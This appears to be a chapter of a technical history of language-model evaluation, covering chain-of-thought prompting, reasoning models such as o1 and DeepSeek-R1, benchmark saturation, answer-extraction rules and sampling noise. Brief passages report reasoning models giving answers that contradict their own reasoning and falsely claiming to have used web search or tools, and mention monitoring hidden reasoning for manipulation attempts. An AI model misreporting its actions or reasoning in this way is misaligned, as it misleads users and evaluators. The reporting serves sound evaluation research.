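| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 71.8% | 70.0% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 68.9% | 69.5% |

The leaderboard's comparison covers 25 models. The eight available only through their developers' services all scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower than the developers had reported. Of the 17 models with public weights, 16 came within 1.8 points of the reported score. The lower scores may have causes other than companies inflating their results. A chat model may do worse with a prompt designed for base models, and the tested version may differ from the one in the developer's report. Claude 2.1's reported 78.5% is the same figure that Google lists for Claude 2 with chain-of-thought prompting, so part of its drop may come from being tested without that prompting.

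The team could not keep the prompts identical. Claude 2 accepted only text formatted as a conversation. Claude 3 replied to the standard prompt in full sentences, so the team had to add "Answer with only a single letter." The DRAW-1K test had also required stopping a chat model from responding as it normally did.

A shared protocol can also penalize models for writing at length. On GSM8K, Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models stopped generation at a colon, which cut off any model that introduced its calculation with one. Some models scored 0 as a result, though several of them later did decently on the hardest MATH problems, according to the Open LLM Leaderboard's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Hugging Face replaced all the leaderboard's tests in 2024, partly because of such errors and partly because models had matched human scores on several tests.

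### OpenAI drops the worked examples

OpenAI took the opposite approach to Stanford's. In 2024 it published *simple-evals*, the code behind the scores it announced for new models. The code tests models mainly with zero-shot chain of thought and short instructions such as "Solve the following multiple choice problem."

In the accompanying notes, OpenAI said it chose a plain instruction because it believed this gave "a better reflection of the models' performance in realistic usage." It regarded few-shot prompts, and prompts that assign the model a role such as expert programmer, as carryovers from testing base models and from chat models that were worse at following instructions.

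This is a good reason to test a chatbot that way, because users rarely supply five solved problems before asking a question or forbid an explanation. It is a weaker reason to test base models that way, since they may not follow the instruction. OpenAI did not use the method for every test; *simple-evals* still uses three examples for DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic.

The new method also did not make scores from different companies comparable. OpenAI's table copies other developers' published scores and lists their prompts as "unknown". For Gemini Ultra on MMLU, it uses the 83.7% scored with five examples instead of the 90.04% scored with reasoning. It lists GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4, at 86.7%, which OpenAI obtained with reasoning. The comparison therefore favored OpenAI's model, just as Google's announcement had favored Gemini by using reasoning only for Gemini's score.

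Other reports then repeated such figures. *ChatGLM* (2024), on a family of Chinese models, says the developers tested knowledge with MMLU by asking for an answer letter, and used chain-of-thought prompting for the reasoning tests GSM8K, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. But the MMLU scores it gives for two versions of GPT-4 Turbo, 84.7% and 86.7%, are identical to those in OpenAI's table. The same column includes the original GPT-4's 86.4%, so it apparently mixes direct and reasoned scores.

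Evaluation methods could vary even within one laboratory. In the summer of 2024, the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, a family of instruction-tuned models. According to Lambert, who worked on it, many of the evaluations mixed zero-shot and few-shot prompting. For MMLU, the team left out the examples and asked the model for concise reasoning, then the words "Therefore, the answer is" and a letter in parentheses. The prompt gave this instruction both before and after the question because the grading program looked for an exact match. The questions were the same as in 2020, but a score now also depended on how well the model reasoned and whether it gave the closing phrase.

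### MMLU-Pro is built for written reasoning

By 2024 the best models all scored 86% to 87% on MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro*, a harder test meant to separate them again. They ran eight small models on the original questions and removed the 5,886 that more than four of the models got right. They then added science and engineering problems, many requiring several steps of calculation, from a teaching website and two other datasets.

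Next they used GPT-4 Turbo to write more wrong options, raising the total per question from four to as many as ten, which makes a correct guess much less likely. Some of the new options turned out to be correct, so the team had another model flag suspicious ones and asked human experts to check them. The finished test has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects.

The standard prompt gives five examples with written reasoning. A program searches the response for the words "answer is" followed by a letter. If that fails, it tries a second pattern, and if that fails too, it picks an option at random. Wang, Ma and colleagues also had models answer both tests directly. The table shows how many percentage points reasoning added.

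| Model | Gain on MMLU | Gain on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +19.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.2 | +15.3 |

GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model at the time, scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro with reasoning and about 53.5% with direct answers. GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.7% and about 48.4%. The two models were about 1 point apart on MMLU. MMLU-Pro's harder questions widened the gap to about 5 points with direct answers, and reasoning widened it to about 9.

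The experiment does not show which change to the test made reasoning so valuable, because the new version has more options, more calculation and fewer easy questions. Filtering out questions that small models could answer probably removed many that require only a fact. However, the team examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes and attributed 39% to flawed reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge of the subject and 12% to miscalculation, which suggests that knowledge still matters.

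The result is a strong argument against using direct answers on tests of this kind, because they would understate both models' performance by at least 15 points, and by different amounts. MMLU-Pro scores also depended less on prompt wording, varying by about 2 points across 24 prompt styles, compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU.

Hugging Face adopted MMLU-Pro for its new leaderboard within weeks. The original protocol was still in use in late 2025. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on Liquid AI's family of small models, reports prompting the models with five reasoned examples laid out as a conversation and an instruction to think step by step, and letting them write up to 8,192 tokens.

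### The gains come mostly from mathematics and logic

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked which kinds of questions benefit from written reasoning. They first searched 4,642 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers. These papers contained 1,218 such comparisons, which they grouped by type of task.

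Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols or following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three groups, average performance rose from 45.5 to 56.9, while on all other tasks it rose from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues did not consider this 0.7-point gain a real advantage, because reasoning takes more computation, and using the same computation for several direct attempts might have helped as much.

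Researchers tend to publish methods that work on the tasks they chose, so the team also ran its own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets. They checked that models told to answer immediately gave the answer early, and adapted the grading program to each model and dataset so that it could read nearly all the answers. The results followed the same pattern. The largest gains from reasoning were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. Reasoning made little or no difference on tests of everyday knowledge, language understanding and reading. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not change which tasks benefited.

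Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it can be expressed in a natural and widely accepted formal system, as multiplying 12 by 4 can. Their definition excludes some questions that take thought to answer, such as one from CommonsenseQA about where on a river a person could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Many tasks are in between, such as murder mysteries in which the culprit must have a motive, a means and an opportunity.

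This distinction helps explain some odd results. For example, reasoning helps with MMLU's questions on moral scenarios, on which GPT-3 did badly, even though they seem to have nothing to do with mathematics. Each question describes two situations and asks for a judgment on both. A model that has to give a letter immediately must make both judgments and find the option that combines them without writing out any steps.

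On MMLU as a whole, up to 95% of the gain from reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. This strongly suggests that the benefit comes from calculation, but an evaluator could not use the equals sign to decide in advance which questions need reasoning, because it may appear only in the response.

The team also separated planning, which turns a problem into equations or a program, from execution, which works out the result. Written steps helped mainly with execution. Accuracy was higher still when the model wrote the plan and ordinary software executed it. In ChatGPT's attempt at the DRAW-1K problem, for example, the equations were right, and an equation solver would have returned 21 and 7.

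Sprague and colleagues conclude that people can use chain-of-thought prompting selectively and save computation without losing accuracy. That is reasonable advice for running a service, but evaluators also have to consider that a model can get similar average scores under both methods while giving different answers, as Gemini Ultra's results on MMLU show. A benchmark may also mix recall with calculation, in which case a direct score measures knowledge on some questions and mental arithmetic on others. It is safest to run both methods on a sample and report direct scores alone only where the two agree closely.

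### Experiments in 2026 find similar differences between tasks

Kurtulush's 2026 results fit the pattern, with a large gain on GSM8K and a small one on MMLU. The pattern also holds for questions about images. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) compares direct answers with chain-of-thought prompting in models that take both text and images, and finds that the effect varies greatly by task. Reasoning made little difference or lowered the score on perception tasks, which mostly require seeing what is in the picture.

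*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) tested two small models on 25 tasks. Written reasoning raised average accuracy from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B. These gains are much larger than those Sprague and colleagues found outside mathematics and logic, though the average depends heavily on which tasks are included. On some tasks, the models did worse with reasoning.

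They then made one change to the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, just before each model began to reply to the direct prompt. This raised average accuracy to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, above the scores with written reasoning, and the replies used about a tenth as many tokens. But they had built a separate change for each question, using information about which activations led to the correct answer, so an evaluator could not count the resulting scores as the models' own. The results do suggest that a low direct score can reflect a model's failure to use what it has already computed, as well as a lack of room to calculate.

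## September 2024 to 2026: reasoning models change the prompts and the tests

Until autumn 2024, evaluators usually used the prompt to control whether a model reasoned before answering, either asking for steps or forbidding them. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Other developers released similar models within months. Evaluators had to rewrite their prompts for these models and soon needed harder tests.

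### Rewards for correct answers lead to long reasoning

A prompted model writes steps that imitate the solutions in its training text. Developers train a reasoning model on whether its own steps lead to right answers, which is training a prompted model may not have had. OpenAI published few details of o1's training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek started from a base model and a short template that told it to reason first and then answer. For each training question, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program gave each attempt one reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping to the format, and ignored the content of the reasoning. The training then compared each attempt with the others on the same question:

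Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. Training makes the text of that attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose all 16 attempts keep to the format and 4 are correct. Aᵢ is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one is correct, its Aᵢ is +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

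The reward did not depend on length, but the responses grew steadily longer during training, presumably because longer attempts were correct more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This model, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read, so DeepSeek used further training, including worked examples of readable reasoning, to make R1.

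Words like "wait" matter because they often introduce a correction. By Branwen's formula, pⁿ, a model that gets 90% of steps right has about a 0.5% chance of solving a 50-step problem. If the model notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, each step effectively succeeds 99% of the time, and the chance rises to about 61%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why long solutions, which had hurt GPT-2, could help a model trained to correct itself.

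### o1 on a mathematics contest

The AIME has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guesses are rarely right and grading is simple. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 and an early version, o1-preview, with GPT-4o on the 2024 exam.

| Method | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Vote over 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
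| Best of 1,000 attempts, chosen by a trained scoring program | not given | not given | 93% |

The main text of the announcement gives GPT-4o's score as 12%, or 1.8 problems out of 15, while the table gives 9%. The text does not explain the difference, but it hardly affects the comparison.

GPT-4o normally writes out its work on mathematics problems too, so the table probably compares two kinds of written reasoning rather than reasoning against immediate answers. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem added only 4 points, which left it far below o1's score from a single attempt. This kind of voting doesn't help on problems where the model rarely reaches the right answer. OpenAI also ran o1 at its highest computing setting, so a single attempt could involve a great deal of text.

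The other results followed the pattern Sprague and colleagues had found for prompted reasoning. o1 scored 94.8% on MATH, compared with 60.3% for GPT-4o, and 90.8% on MMLU, compared with 88.0%. o1-preview did slightly better than o1 on MMLU. People who compared responses from o1-preview and GPT-4o preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on abstract visual puzzles, tested o1 on these puzzles, and it scored only modestly.

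### Worked examples and "think step by step" lose their use

OpenAI had already dropped worked examples from most of its own tests, and reasoning models gave developers a stronger reason to do so. DeepSeek found that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" R1's performance, and advised users to describe the problem, specify the output format and give no examples. For its own evaluation, DeepSeek rewrote the few-shot prompts of MMLU-Pro and two Chinese tests as zero-shot prompts, because examples with short reasoning might hurt R1's performance.

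DeepSeek did not publish scores with and without examples, so the size of the effect is unclear. It may occur because the model imitates the few sentences of reasoning in the examples instead of working as it did in training. OpenAI gave similar advice in its first documentation for o1. According to VentureBeat, it told users to keep prompts simple and avoid asking for a chain of thought, since the model already reasons internally. A later guide, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, was less strict about examples, recommending that users try a prompt without them first and add some if needed.

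Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, measured the effect that the older instruction to think step by step still had. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times under each condition. One prompt told the model to think step by step, and another told it to answer directly, without explanation or thinking.

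| Model | Change in average score with "Think step by step" |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | +3.1 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | −3.3 |

The three reasoning models took 20 to 80% longer with the phrase. Their scores changed little because they could reason before answering with or without it. An evaluator could once get a direct answer from a chatbot by forbidding explanations, as Shakarian and colleagues did with ChatGPT. The same instruction now shortens a reasoning model's visible reply but may not stop it from reasoning first.

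The phrase also lowered the scores of some older models. When Meincke and colleagues counted only questions that a model got right all 25 times, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 17.2 points lower with the phrase. Writing out steps helped the model on hard questions but sometimes led it to wrong answers on easy ones.

### Letter probabilities come after the reasoning

Log-likelihood scoring uses the probabilities a model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" right after the question. A reasoning model begins its chain of thought at that point, so these probabilities no longer show which answer it would give.

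An evaluator can let an open model reason before measuring its answer probabilities. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images and video as well as text, includes 13 open models with a thinking mode. It lets each model write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, cuts the text at a chosen length, adds the marker that ends the reasoning, and then reads the probabilities of the answer labels.

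The number they get this way means something different from the one in the original MMLU test. In the earlier formula for majority voting, each chain of reasoning r adds P(r | q) × P(a | q, r) to the total probability of answer a to question q. After one chain, the evaluator sees only P(a | q, r) for that chain. If the chain concludes that the answer is C, the model will usually give C a probability near 100%, whether or not the argument is sound. To estimate how likely the model is to answer C overall, the evaluator has to sample many chains and average the probabilities.

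An evaluator can also insert an empty chain of thought to force an immediate answer, but this doesn't always match the model's own setting for answering without reasoning. In *S1Arena-MM*, both methods produced the same prompt for the Qwen3.5 models. Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with an empty chain than with thinking switched off.

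None of this works on a service that does not return probabilities. Users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 would not return them and accepted only a temperature of 1.

### Some providers hide the reasoning

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. It wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of, for example, an attempt to manipulate the user. This requires the model to be free to write its reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI did not want to train it to keep the reasoning presentable. It also did not want to show users reasoning that hadn't been trained that way. The company cited user experience and competitive advantage as further reasons.

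In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) took the last reason to mean that competitors might train their own models on the reasoning. He objected that developers had to pay for tokens they could not see, and called the policy a big step backwards for anyone who needs to understand how a model handled a complex prompt.

According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, developers still could not read the reasoning tokens in 2026, but they could see how many a response used and request a summary. In the guide's sample record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. If a response reaches its length limit during the reasoning, the developer may pay for it and receive no visible answer.

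Wei and colleagues had read LaMDA's solutions to check the reasoning behind its correct answers. Outsiders could still mark o1's final answers, but they could not read its full reasoning to see how it reached them. From a summary of the reasoning, it's hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from a misread question or a slip in the last line, or whether a right answer was a guess.

For *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence tested a range of reasoning models and used another language model to examine their reasoning. All the models they investigated sometimes gave a final answer that differed from the conclusion of their reasoning, or a confident answer after uncertain reasoning. Many top models also wrote in their reasoning that they had searched the web or used a tool when they had no access to one. The team asked providers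 to reveal more of the reasoning. Third parties can see only summaries of the reasoning from OpenAI's models, and these may omit such mismatches.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o mixes the effect of reasoning with every other difference between the two models. From 2025, some developers let users turn a model's reasoning on or off, which allows a better comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was an early example. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions about the form of a reply, it scored 93.2% with extended thinking and 90.8% without, according to R&D World.

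Alibaba's Qwen team published results for many more tests. The team first used reinforcement learning to train its largest model to reason, then trained it on a mixture of examples, some with reasoning and some with an empty space where the reasoning would be (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). A flag in the prompt controls whether the model reasons. The table also includes an older instruction-tuned model from the same team.

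| Test | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-235B, thinking off | Qwen3-235B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 18.9 | 40.1 | 85.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 15.0 | 24.7 | 81.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 26.6 | 37.7 | 80.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 30.7 | 35.3 | 70.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 62.9 | 71.1 |
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected MMLU) | 86.8 | 89.2 | 92.7 |
| IFEval | 84.1 | 83.2 | 83.4 |

With thinking, the score more than doubled on the 2024 AIME and more than tripled on the 2025 contest. Thinking added 8 points on GPQA Diamond, 3.5 on MMLU-Redux and almost nothing on IFEval.

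The comparison is imperfect because the two modes used different sampling settings and, on LiveCodeBench, different prompts. With thinking off, the LiveCodeBench prompt told the model to return only the program. The team removed that instruction with thinking on, which may explain part of the 35-point gain on that benchmark.

With thinking off, a model can still write out its reasoning before it answers, whereas evaluations in 2020 usually asked for the answer immediately. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 153 tokens per GSM8K problem with thinking off, which is enough for an ordinary worked solution. With thinking on, it wrote an average of 744 tokens and scored about the same. Grade-school problems apparently need some written steps, but not thousands of tokens. When the evaluators allowed only 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% with thinking off but 18.0% with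 it on, because nearly all its responses with thinking on hit the limit before reaching an answer. Comparing the two modes therefore compares short reasoning with long reasoning, and understates the difference between long reasoning and an immediate answer.

Reasoning also has large effects in later tests of long, interactive tasks. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of models with different information must coordinate to defuse a simulated bomb. Teams running Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 games with thinking off and 59.7% with unlimited thinking. By contrast, the FlagEval team found in 2025 that written reasoning brought no notable gain on questions about images.

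### Old tests stop separating the best models

OpenAI used the AIME for o1 because leading models did so well on GSM8K and MATH that these tests no longer distinguished them. MATH had been useful for this purpose for only about three years. The AIME has new problems every year, but it didn't stay useful for long either. By spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.0% on the 2024 contest.

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, traced this turnover through the announcements of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They collected 52 benchmarks that these companies had used and counted a benchmark as saturated once any of the companies' models scored at least 80%. By that standard, 27 were saturated. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, 8 from 2024, and 2 from earlier years, both of which tested video understanding. Once a company's model did well on a benchmark, the company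 tended to report it less often for later models or drop it.

Deveci and Ataman conclude that models have surpassed nearly all benchmarks from before 2025, but by their own counts the share is at most 73%. Ten of the unsaturated tests are from before 2025, so even if all 27 saturated ones are too, models have surpassed 27 of 37. The companies also chose which tests to report, and may have preferred new ones on which their models still had room to improve. Still, models clearly saturate benchmarks quickly, and they did so before reasoning models too, since GLUE lasted only about a year.

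As test questions got harder, different people wrote them. Students had collected MMLU's questions from free websites. According to Lambert, graduate students, PhDs and professors wrote the questions for the next generation of tests, such as GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. Software tests moved from writing short programs to repairing real projects, as in SWE-bench. By 2026, developers were also testing models on whole pieces of professional work. The experts who wrote tasks for one such test, GDPval, averaged 14 years of experience in their industries.

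Harder questions are also harder to check. Lambert cites a question from Humanity's Last Exam about which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Laboratories have made only about five atoms of it, and it is probably solid at room temperature and reactive, which would make it neither a gas nor noble in the usual sense. Because of such errors, scores on most tests level off at 90 to 95%.

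### From 5% to 97.6% and from 8% to 74.2%

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, including the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its release.

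Humanity's Last Exam covers many academic subjects and was meant to stay difficult for longer than MMLU had. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), by Phan, Gatti and colleagues, reports a best score of 8% on the full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the test, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis measured a score of 68% on HLE-Diamond for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026.

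### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

The switch from ordinary solutions to long reasoning can't explain most of either rise, because the starting scores already came from reasoning models. The 8% on Humanity's Last Exam was o1's score, and the leading models that attempted Tier 4 in July 2025 all reasoned at length. Long reasoning may well have been necessary for the later scores, but it was clearly not enough in 2025. Between the earlier and later scores, developers trained new models with more computation and better methods, some of which improved the reasoning itself.

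Test conditions also differed in the use of tools. Claude Fable 5.2 could use them on Humanity's Last Exam, whereas o1 could not. Being able to look up a fact or run a calculation makes it a different test, and without a score for the same model with no tools, nobody can tell how many of the 66 points came from them. The software around a model can also greatly affect its score. Lambert cites an extreme case from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% in one environment by itself and 97.1% with hand-designed software supporting it.

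The Qwen results can be used to estimate roughly how much long reasoning contributed to gains in an earlier period. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3 scored 66.5 points higher than Qwen2.5-72B with thinking on and 9.7 points higher with thinking off, about 15% of the full gain. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 22.1 points higher with thinking on and 13.9 points higher with thinking off, about 63% of the full gain. Long reasoning thus accounts for most of the improvement on contest mathematics and a smaller part of it on science questions. These estimates are uncertain because Qwen3 was trained to reason before it learned to answer without thinking, and the earlier training may have improved its short solutions too.

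Another possible explanation is that the models had seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training. Deveci and Ataman point out that scores often drop when a newer, harder test replaces an old one, which could be because the new questions are harder or because the old scores were inflated. To reduce this risk, the FlagEval team collected or wrote new problems, including 41 from recent college courses. They ran each model on every problem four times. On the hard problems, reasoning models still did consistently better than their non-thinking counterparts. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were so few questions, but memorized answers are unlikely to explain all of it.

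## 2025 and 2026: finding the answer in long outputs and measuring the noise

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers with a letter or a number, and the text differs from run to run. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how much a model's score depends on the program that extracts the answer from this text and how much it depends on random variation between runs.

### Five rules for finding a letter

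In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested five open reasoning models on MMLU: three Qwen3 models of different sizes and two 8-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. Each model could write up to 4,096 tokens per question. The team used five different rules to find the answer letters, and counted an output as wrong if the rule found nothing.

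| Rule | What it accepts as the answer | Qwen3 models, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Strict match | Text after "The answer is" or a close variant | 8B, 32B, 14B |
| Flexible | The last letter in parentheses, such as "(C)" | 8B, 14B, 32B |
| Many phrasings | Also "C is the correct answer" and similar wordings | 14B, 32B, 8B |
| Last letter | The last A, B, C or D that stands by itself | 14B first |
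| Instructed format | A letter in a field that the prompt asks for | not given |

The smallest Qwen3 model ranked first under two of these rules and last under another. On GSM8K, where the answer is a number, Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% under the strict rule, 89.6% under the rule with many phrasings, and 93.5% when the prompt specified the format.

The rules went wrong on one of Qwen3-32B's outputs, which ended with "the correct answer is:" followed by the option's text in typesetting commands instead of its letter. The strict rule found nothing. The rule with many phrasings missed this final statement and took an answer from the middle of the reasoning. The last-letter rule recorded "C", which was a unit of measurement in the option's text. Questions that ask which statement is *not* correct cause another kind of error, because a rule that searches for "correct" can pick up an option that the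 model mentioned only to reject it.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, graded the same saved Qwen3-8B solutions to the 1,319 GSM8K test problems three times, changing only the rule for finding the answer. Accuracy was 90.4% when the rule took the last number in each solution and 87.9% when it took the number after a fixed marker. A looser rule, which looked for an equals sign or phrases such as "answer is", gave 54.6% because it often picked up a result from the middle of the calculation.

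The problem is smaller when the prompt asks for the answer format that the extraction rule looks for. *ABCD* (2026) used patterns adapted from MMLU-Pro, whose prompt tells the model to finish with "answer is" and a letter. For most of the models it tested, the first pattern worked on more than 95% of outputs. The remaining few percent can still matter when leading models are a point or two apart.

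### Outputs that stop before the answer

In Jo and colleagues' MMLU test, between 2.8% and 6.8% of outputs reached the 4,096-token limit before the model had finished reasoning, mostly because it had started repeating itself. The score for an unfinished output depends on the rule used to extract the answer. The best rule for the DeepSeek model based on Qwen3 looked for set phrases and found no answer in 55% of that model's unfinished outputs. The best rule for Qwen3-8B accepted any single capital letter. It found an answer in all but 4% of the unfinished outputs, and 42% of them counted as correct.

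Evaluators also disagree about how to score an output with no readable answer. Jo and colleagues mark it wrong, while the MMLU-Pro program of Wang and colleagues picks an option at random. If 6% of outputs have no readable answer, random guessing adds about 1.5 percentage points to the score when there are four options and about 0.6 when there are ten.

A low output limit can make a model score far below its ability. In Verma's GSM8K experiment, 59% of Qwen3-8B's solutions hit a limit of 256 tokens, and accuracy was 51.6%. With 1,024 tokens, only 0.2% hit the limit and accuracy was 93.2%. Raising the limit again to 4,096 changed seven of the 1,319 final answers, none from wrong to right. Verma therefore recommends raising the limit until almost no output reaches it, and publishing the share that still does.

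Raising the token limit won't help a model that is stuck in a loop. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that responses close to a limit of 32,768 tokens were almost always wrong. Longer responses were wrong more often even when the model had finished them, so the limit only partly explains the errors.

### Asking for the answer a second time

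Jo and colleagues proposed replacing the rules with a second call to the model. The software sends the model the question and the model's earlier output, followed by "Answer:", with reasoning switched off. For a multiple-choice question, the software can compare the probabilities of the letters, as evaluators did in 2020. Kojima and colleagues had used a very similar second prompt in 2022, and Jo and colleagues say that the method isn't technically new.

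| Model | Best of the rules | Second call | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek's Llama-based 8B | 64.8% | 68.8% | +4.0 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen3-based 8B | 77.6% | 80.7% | +3.1 |

The Qwen3 models now rank by size. Jo and colleagues take this as a sign that the new scores are more accurate, which is plausible but assumes that the larger models are better at MMLU. Their manual check is stronger evidence. They read the reasoning in 300 outputs where the rule and the second call disagreed, to see which answer the model had reached. The second call matched their reading far more often than the rule did.

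Some of the gain may come from the model answering again rather than from finding an answer it had already given. This is most likely with unfinished outputs, which may contain no conclusion to find. Only 2.8% of Qwen3-32B's outputs were unfinished, and 37% of those already counted as correct, so unfinished outputs can account for at most 1.8 of the 5.0 points it gained. For Qwen3-8B, they could account for the whole gain.

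The team also had other models make the second call. When Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, read Qwen3-32B's outputs, the score was 86.9%, almost as high as when Qwen3-32B read its own. But when Qwen3-8B read the outputs of the weaker Llama-based model, the score rose to 72.5%, nearly 4 points higher than when the Llama-based model read its own, apparently because Qwen3-8B corrected some answers. Jo and colleagues recommend that the model under test make the second call itself.

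The method requires one more call per question, with the whole reasoning as input. The reply can be a single token, so this call takes much less time than writing the reasoning. However, the second answer sometimes differs from one the model had stated explicitly. The second call also did not always produce higher scores. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 91.1% with it and 91.9% with the rule for many phrasings.

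### Why a sampled score changes from run to run

In the cafeteria example from the beginning, the model gave the right option, A, a probability of 20%. Log-likelihood scoring marks the question wrong every time, because a forward pass on the same text always produces the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the software instead sampled the letter at a temperature of 1, the model would be right about one time in five.

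*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests using the model's probability of the correct letter as the score, so the model would score 0.2 on this question. This is the average score over infinitely many sampled answers and has no sampling noise.

This works only if the model answers immediately. With a reasoning model, the evaluator has to sample chains of thought, and the score depends on which ones the model produces.

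The resulting swings can be large. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists one model's scores on repeated runs of the 2024 AIME. Evaluators usually combine the year's two exams into one 30-problem test. The model scored 63.3% on the first run and 80.0% on the second. Over the first 26 runs, its scores ranged from 60.0% to 80.0% and averaged 70.6%. An evaluator who ran the test only once could have honestly reported either 60.0% or 80.0%.

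### Two kinds of noise

Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of similar questions. The score on question i is then

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's average score on that question over many attempts, and εᵢ is the luck of a particular attempt. With n questions and K attempts at each, the variance of the overall score is

Var = (Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

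Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model. E[σ²] is the variance due to luck, averaged over the questions. More attempts per question reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both.

Miller's example assumes that the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12. A question with a chance x of success has a sampling variance of x(1 − x), which averages 1/6. For a 30-question AIME with one attempt per question, this gives

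Var = (1/12 + 1/6) / 30 = 1/120

The square root is the standard error, here 0.091, or 9.1 percentage points. The same calculation for 8 and 64 attempts gives the following.

| Attempts per question | Standard error from sampling | Standard error from the choice of questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 5.3 points | 9.1 points |
| 8 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

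The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two parts. Going from 1 attempt to 8 removes most of the noise that repetition can remove. Going from 8 to 64 takes eight times as much computation and lowers the combined error by only half a point. Even with 64 attempts, a 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points in each direction, because 30 problems are a small sample of contest mathematics.

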